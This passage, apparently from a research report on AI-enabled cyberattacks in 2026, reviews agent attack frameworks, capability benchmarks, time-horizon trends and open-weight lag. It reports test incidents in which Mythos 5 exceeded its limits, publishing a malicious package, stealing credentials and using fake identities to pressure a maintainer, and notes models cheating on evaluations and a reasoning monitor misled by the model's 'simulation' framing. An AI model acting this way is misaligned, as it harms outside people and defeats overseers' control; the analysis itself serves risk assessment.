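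The agents had trouble with security software. In one case, they listed the computers that lacked a particular endpoint security product, presumably to find easier targets. In another, endpoint protection blocked several attempts to reach domain controllers. The FBI describes the traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts but warns that the attack may finish before defenders can respond. Google likewise says such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity".

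According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. This is plausible given the tool's design and the simple instructions that were enough in Sperisen and colleagues' experiment. But the FBI doesn't show that beginners carried out the attacks it describes, and some of the tool's users are clearly capable. The security company CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Vapor Panda to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). Google found both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using other frameworks. In one intrusion in the US aerospace sector, an attacker used a framework called CAIRN, apparently unrelated to Cisco Talos's detection toolkit of the same name.

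The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. ThreatRoundup reports that 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels had been found by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The count shows how quickly the tool spread but not how many attacks took place, because security researchers and legitimate testers run it too.

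On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says such campaigns have hit government and law enforcement since at least October. A presidential executive order directs the FBI to use "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), so the term here doesn't mean a system more capable than people.

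The December notice also lists signs that an agent is behind an attack. Agents make decisions quickly, change a failed request and retry it at once, and immediately use any password they find. These signs come from behaviour, so they remain even if the code is compiled or tidied. Conventional attack scripts are also fast, so speed alone is weak evidence, but rapid correction of errors is more distinctive. Some ARTEX traffic also contains the tool's name, which attackers can easily change.

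Nobody has a good count of these attacks. Skinner reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, while ThreatRoundup mentions five confirmed cases in Switzerland. The FBI's December notice doesn't name any victims. The evidence shows that attackers have used agents in real attacks on several continents, but not what share of all attacks involve agents.

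### Whether the other steps still hold attackers back

Agents have weakened the bottleneck argument most for the early stages of an attack. They can search for exposed systems, try known flaws, collect credentials and work out what to attack next, all of which used to take a person's time. TrendAI Research's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, among the first it had seen in which agents carried out attacks from the initial break-in to the data theft. AI also helps attackers deliver malware. Rapid7 found evidence on an exposed server that an attacker had used generative AI while preparing deceptive files and testing ways to get malware onto computers.

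Avoiding detection is still an obstacle, at least for the agents seen so far, but an attacker with many possible targets can tolerate more failures. Suppose a break-in takes 40 hours of skilled work and succeeds half the time, so one person averages one success every two weeks. With an agent, each attempt takes only two hours of the person's attention, but only 10% succeed because the agent is easier to detect. The same person can now make 20 attempts a week and expect two successes, four times the previous rate. These figures are invented, but the attacker gains whenever the attention needed per attempt falls by a larger factor than the success rate.

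The calculation is different for an espionage group that wants to stay hidden inside one ministry, because nothing offsets a lower chance of success and a failed attempt may alert the target. Agents should therefore help criminals who attack many poorly protected organisations sooner than they help spies with a few well-defended targets. Suspected Chinese espionage groups are trying agents anyway, according to Google's report.

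There is less evidence of agents turning access into money. Agents can sort stolen credentials, as "Recon" did, but none of these investigations describes one that negotiated a ransom or laundered the payment. People still choose the targets and set the goals. John Hultquist of Google, quoted by ITPro, expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". If he is right, attackers would be limited more by how quickly defenders respond than by their own skill.

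Check Point Research drew a stronger conclusion in July, before ARTEX had spread widely, writing that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator" and "now runs the operation". In its public summary, it cited China-linked espionage campaigns and the breach of Mexican government agencies, and said that the practice had spread to ordinary criminals. The autumn cases support much of this, since agents perform hands-on work in live attacks and people with no connection to a government use them. But "runs the operation" overstates the AI's role in most cases, because a person set the objective and often broke in first or prepared the instructions.

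The same summary's claim about deployment-ready malware has gained much less support, because none of the AI-written code in these attacks is nearly as advanced as VoidLink. Slopoly was a basic backdoor, the mapping script only collected information, and the agents that did the most damage installed malware that other people had written.

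## What the strongest models have done in laboratory and government tests

Tests by developers and the British government are better evidence of how well the strongest models write malware than the autumn attacks, in which agents mostly installed malware that other people had written. In two tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, put malicious code on the real internet, and the code reached systems and people outside the tests.

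### A malicious package that ran on 15 real systems

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, which required it to break into a made-up company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model wrote a malicious Python package and published it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers get their software, expecting the made-up company to install it.

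Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the package sent that company's access credentials back to the model, which used them to enter a live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

The package reached portability, one of the six levels of success, because it ran on machines the model had never seen. It also had a real but small effect. But these machines were unusually easy to reach. Anthropic writes in its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that all 15 machines probably belonged to security vendors, which deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. The incident therefore doesn't show that an ordinary programmer would have installed the package. The theft of the credentials may also have resulted more from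 a badly configured scanner than from clever malware.

Publishing the code was harder than writing it. Mythos 5 chose its plan within the first 70 actions of the session but didn't publish the package until about action 1,400. It spent most of the session trying to get the package onto PyPI, which required an account and therefore an email address. For a while it also looked for a phone number and the money to pay for one. This supports the argument that coding isn't the main obstacle in an attack, but the model also managed to publish the package without help.

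Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. The incident still shows the model's ability, since the code ran, but the model's description makes it weak evidence of what the model would do for a criminal who asked openly for malware.

Anthropic's July report also describes two other Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests. They used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and one reached several hundred rows of live data. The report describes no malware in either case.

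### Malicious code in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. Its *Incident Report* describes a July exercise in which seven models attacked two simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

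In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the code was a dropper. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas recognised it as malware and warned the maintainer, and the code never became part of the project.

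The dropper itself apparently worked. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to passages from AISI's technical report quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. As with the PyPI package, the malware ran on a stranger's machine, but one that its owner had set up to run suspicious code.

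In another run, code from Mythos 5 executed in at least 53 containers (isolated environments for running programs) that GitHub operates for an automatic update service. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that AISI found no escape from the containers and no damage to GitHub's systems. The same run produced a payload that used GitHub for command and control, but the agent left the key to its account in public, and other agents in the exercise found the key and took over the account. A criminal who made this mistake could lose control of the malware to a rival or the police.

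Neither incident tested the malware against antivirus software on an ordinary computer. Vigilant people, isolated environments and PyPI's automatic checks limited the damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people noticing the attack. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

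Ten of the 122 runs included unauthorised actions, but this share doesn't measure skill. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules, which probably made such actions more likely. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack rather than how good its code was.

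### Finding flaws in real software

Developers' published cyber results mostly cover finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI has given a model this rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November.

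In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives its benchmark scores as 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A stronger model could not score higher on ExploitBench. Anthropic also used ExploitBench to assess Mythos 5, along with CyberGym, another benchmark for finding new flaws.

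The most detailed outside results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Irregular, working with OpenAI, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has ten long, multi-stage operations. The "atomic" set has 22 short tasks in three areas.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
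|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions that don't fit the results well, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. In total, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

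Some of the successes involved widely used software. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in several versions of an open-source database system, including the latest, and wrote an exploit that let it run its own code on the server. It also exploited a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary computer.

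These results go well beyond toy problems, but they concern gaining access, not the payload that runs afterwards. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which refers to "many" well-protected systems, but it does show that the rating doesn't mean the model can break into every system.

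The evasion score is probably the most relevant to malware, and it hardly changed, while every other score above zero rose. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once. It had perfect averages in the other two areas, so the two it never solved must have been evasion challenges. This fits the expectation that models improve more slowly at making malware survive than at making it work. The evidence is thin, though, because Irregular didn't publish the number of evasion challenges, and a few very easy or very hard ones could hide an improvement.

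### Breaking into simulated networks

To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, AISI has them break into cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many connected machines. The first range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and has a planted route for the model to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, became the first to complete it. AISI reported that the model also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in the same round of tests. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

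AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

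| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which most headlines cited, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be high. The results published on 1 December cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how Anthropic's or Google's would compare.

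Zero Energy had automated security controls, but its most important omission was a team to watch for alerts and respond to them. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore couldn't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive team much longer to react than some victims of ARTEX had. Attackers using that tool sometimes gained high-level access in under three hours.

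The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems and no real users. This could make an attack easier, because there was less to search, or harder, because there were fewer ways in. More seriously, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started inside the network. The 12 successes are therefore better evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a network from the inside than of how well it breaks in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

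Internet access was off, so the models couldn't download tools during the attack. They built or repaired their own tools, formed hypotheses about how the network worked and tested them. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. This is also the part of the result most relevant to malware, because the models wrote attack software for an unfamiliar target and used it successfully.

### How close these tests come to malware

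None of these tests directly measures how well a model writes malware. A capture-the-flag challenge ends when the model finds the hidden information, and FrontierCyber checks whether the model has met a stated security objective. A model could pass both without writing a program that avoids detection, restarts after a reboot and takes commands from an operator. The Zero Energy results count the networks the models solved but don't separately score the tools they wrote.

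The Mythos 5 incidents come closer, because the model wrote complete malicious programs that ran on other people's machines. But they were accidents that Anthropic and AISI reconstructed afterwards, with no fixed task, no comparison between models and no count of failed attempts. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model could attack often and still write poor code, so this finding doesn't show that Astra writes better malware.

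Developers and governments may have little reason to test payloads separately. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, already succeeded in every run in Madrid and Naples, and a model that can write a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a database system can almost certainly write a program that copies files. It is much less certain that the program would survive on a well-defended company's computers, because the only score here that measures evasion on its own is 52%, and the hardest network test had no active defenders.

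In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. When a model finds a shortcut, its score can overstate the skill the task was meant to measure. This matters less on Zero Energy, which had no intended route, although the extra access at the start may also have inflated scores. AISI also found that raising the limit on computing power changes agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, so a model may fail only because it reached the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. AISI describes the successful models' results as a lower bound.

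### The tested model and the product

Most of these results come from models that were easier to misuse than the versions customers get. Testers usually switch off only some of a model's safeguards, so "safeguards off" can mean different things in different tests.

| Setting | Training to refuse | Filters against cyber misuse | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's PyPI incident | On | Off | Open by mistake |
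| AISI's July exercise | On | Off | Open on purpose |
| Zero Energy | Not an obstacle | Off | Off |
| OpenAI's jailbreak tests | On | Off | Not relevant |
| Public product | On | On | Depends on the product |

A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, not what a criminal with an ordinary subscription would get from it. The results are relevant to the risk from people who get past the safeguards or steal the model, and to the risk of accidents inside the organisations that test it. AISI states that its Zero Energy results do not reflect public use, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber help than those on the version AISI had tested.

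Ordinary customers could use GPT-6 Astra for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as writing exploits. Approved security professionals can apply for broader access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a separate model, released in November, for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits set by the researcher. OpenAI's customers therefore get very different abilities depending on how thoroughly the company has checked them.

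It is harder to measure how well the safeguards work than what the models can do without them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is about 59% for GPT-6 Astra and over 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

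One successful attempt isn't enough for a large project, though. An attacker who needed five separate answers from GPT-6 Astra would have to make about 59 attempts on average, and the model would refuse most of them. That many refusals would give a monitoring system a good chance to flag the account. The real number of attempts could be lower, however, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can probably reuse it. OpenAI's percentages cover only the model's own refusals and leave out the filters in the finished product.

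Anthropic checked whether its product safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it disclosed in July, including the PyPI attack. The filters that come with its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the filters for autonomous coding would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to classify the attack as posing no risk to anyone.

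These results suggest that an ordinary customer would have trouble repeating the attacks. But the check was fairly easy for the filters, because the models had attacked systems openly and had not tried to evade the filters. A criminal could split the work into requests that look harmless, as the developer of HONESTCUE did with the code for its downloader.

Safeguards on open-weight models offer much less protection, because users can remove them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro without safeguards gives a realistic picture of what is available to an attacker who has the hardware to run it.

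## How fast the ability has grown and how far it can be projected

The main test series that compare successive language models measure hacking or general software work. None of them sets each new model the same malware-writing tasks and counts how many of the resulting programs work. Estimates of how fast the ability has grown therefore rely on indirect measures, some much closer to malware writing than others.

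### Substitutes for a malware series

The closest substitute is to compare separate payload experiments, such as Botacin's with GPT-3 and the one in Madrid and Naples with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model did far better, but the experiments used different languages, components and tests, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of growth.

Even a repeated payload test might not be very informative now, because strong models already score close to the maximum in *ORCAGen* and in the Madrid and Naples experiment. Further growth would be visible only in larger programs or in malware that survives on defended machines, and both are harder to score.

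Tests of exploit writing are the next closest, followed by hacking challenges in general. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models solved just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. AISI uses "apprentice" for tasks that suit someone with about one to three years' experience.

Success rates cannot rise above 100%, so researchers often track trends with time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies it to more than a hundred software tasks. Some researchers use a stricter 80% success rate, which gives a shorter horizon. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, after t months it will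 be H × 2^(t/d).

### Time horizons for hacking

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a compiled program. AISI measured task length by how long human experts need, timing them on more than a third of the tasks and having experts estimate the rest. In November 2025, it calculated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length they could complete with 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

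The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time after AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process.

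That limit was 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with up to 100 million in AISI's simulated networks. It keeps results comparable across years but makes the horizons too short. With the 2.5-million-token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that models complete half the time, has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

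These tasks are closer to writing malware than ordinary programming is, because the models have to write code that attacks something. But a task ends once the model has exploited the weakness, so none of the time is spent writing a payload that keeps running after a reboot, takes orders from an operator or hides from security software.

### METR's figures for software work

METR's series is less directly related to malware but more recent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

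If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 times a year and grows by a factor of 2^3.33, or about ten. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
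| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, older estimate | Software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mainly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The two METR horizons alone give a slower rate. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling about every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from March 2025, it would now be about 47 hours.

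The two figures differ partly because a trend line uses many models, while the endpoints are only two measurements, each with a large error. The choice of dates also matters, because trends normally use model release dates and METR may publish a result months after a release. If the models with the first and last horizons came out 17 months apart instead of 20, the endpoints would also give 3.6 months.

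The change of tasks is probably more important. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours on the older tasks. Growing from 5 hours to 27 in the following year takes 2.4 doublings, or one every 4.9 months, so progress seems to have slowed just as METR reported its fastest rate. This would make sense if the new tasks are harder for a model than old tasks of the same length. Opus 4.5 would then score well under five hours on the new tasks, and the growth since would be larger. The 27 hours should therefore not be read as the next point on the old chart.

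Another estimate shows the pace increasing. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### How reliable the horizons are

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that also holds for the new tasks, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

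An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, but an error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler gives a possible example that METR's published data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from METR's estimate.

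Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on some of the early growth. It matters less for the rise from 1 hour to 27, because above half an hour difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

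Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. This is why estimates for the newest models are so imprecise. When Opus 4.6 came out, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

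A model's time horizon also depends on the type of work. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and about three hours on Lyptus Research's hacking tasks. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that fourfold gap equals almost a year of progress. The real gap may be smaller, because the tests differed in other ways, including how much text the model could process. Still, applying METR's 27 hours directly to hacking would probably overestimate what models can do, and the error could be larger for malware that has to survive.

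### From software tasks to malware

If the horizon is 27 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. It would reach about 196 hours with the 4.2-month doubling time calculated from the endpoints, and about 89 hours with METR's older estimate of seven months. A program that takes a skilled person seven weeks to write could be serious malware, but a 50% time horizon on checkable software tasks differs in several ways from the ability to write deployable malware.

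The 50% success rate is less of a problem for an attacker than for an ordinary company. Time-horizon estimates generally assume that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, following

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b),

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. The model then has a 20% chance at a task five times longer than its 50% horizon. With H at 27 hours, that is a task of 135 hours. Ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

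Attempts can also be very cheap. A run of 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the cheaper model succeeded only once in 20 runs, a success would still cost about $24. The low price doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all.

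Retries only help if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded, so it matters how easily the results can be checked. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

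A computer can easily check whether a malware payload works, but nobody can quickly check whether it would go unnoticed for three months inside a bank. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at almost everything except evasion, which fits the pattern of models improving faster at skills that are easy to check.

Design is also hard to check. METR's latest tasks include some that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Deciding what a malware framework should do is a similar task, and a person did much of it for VoidLink.

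VoidLink also shows that a horizon isn't an upper limit on what someone can build with a model. Its developer used an AI coding tool in late November and early December 2025, when no public model had a horizon of more than about five hours on METR's tasks. A programmer would need far longer than that to write an 88,000-line framework. The developer managed it by splitting the work into short sprints and testing the results. A horizon measures what a model does alone, so a capable attacker can already build things that the trend seems to put months or years away. As horizons grow, the work needs less splitting and supervision, which should help less skilled attackers more.

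The weakest assumption is that defences stay the same. A benchmark task doesn't change from year to year, but security companies study new malware and update their products, and their customers install patches. Defenders also use the same models to find flaws. A tenfold increase in horizon could therefore leave attackers' success rate unchanged or raise it sharply, depending on how quickly defenders adapt. AISI writes that its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to its tests.

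In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even without an opponent. He compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The estimates for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

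The direction of Naam's finding is convincing, but the larger ratios probably overstate the gap. They compare the best models anywhere with whichever models OpenAI and Google use. The extrapolated 26.7 hours is also for 80% success, while METR's 27 hours in November was for only 50%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of METR's figure, it is about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure. Critics also note that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the companies' horizons.

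An attack on a particular company resembles the messy work in Naam's data more than it resembles a benchmark, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what is there or whether the attack can succeed. But criminals, unlike employees, can choose their work. A group that scans thousands of organisations for one known flaw picks targets where the task is short and the result is easy to check. The benchmark trend is therefore a better guide to large campaigns against weakly defended targets than to an intrusion at one well-defended company.

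The trend could also change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers couldn't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

AI's contribution to AI research is a reason to expect faster growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firm the estimate is. If it is right, even projections that assume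 a doubling time of 3.6 months may be too low. But this estimate, too, is about well-specified tasks, so it is not a reason to expect the same speed-up in evading security products.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best commercial models come with filters and account checks. An attacker can avoid these by waiting for an open-weight model of the same ability. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated the wait at four to seven months for hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

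AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has only a few such networks. The longer lag on the simulated network may mean open-weight models are worse at sustaining a long operation than at carrying out the individual steps.

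A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because ability may also be doubling faster. If the horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months makes it shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2025 lag of six to ten months meant a horizon 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter, and a lag of four to seven months means one 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. If hacking ability now doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's software horizon does, a lag of four to seven months means a horizon 2.2 to 3.8 times shorter. The gap in ability may therefore have shrunk only a little, even though defenders have much less time to prepare.

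Open-weight models have improved in absolute terms. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, scored 16.7%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 40.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model released between the two, scored 73.5%.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was the next large step. AISI and CAISI tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it also completed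 the 20-hour network attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, only three months earlier, though a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

The size of the lag depends on whether we count the first success or reliable success. The date of the first success is more relevant for someone who can tolerate nine failures.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyberattack material

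Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides rare evidence on whether a developer can keep hacking ability out of an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training. During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the company removed cyberattack material from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

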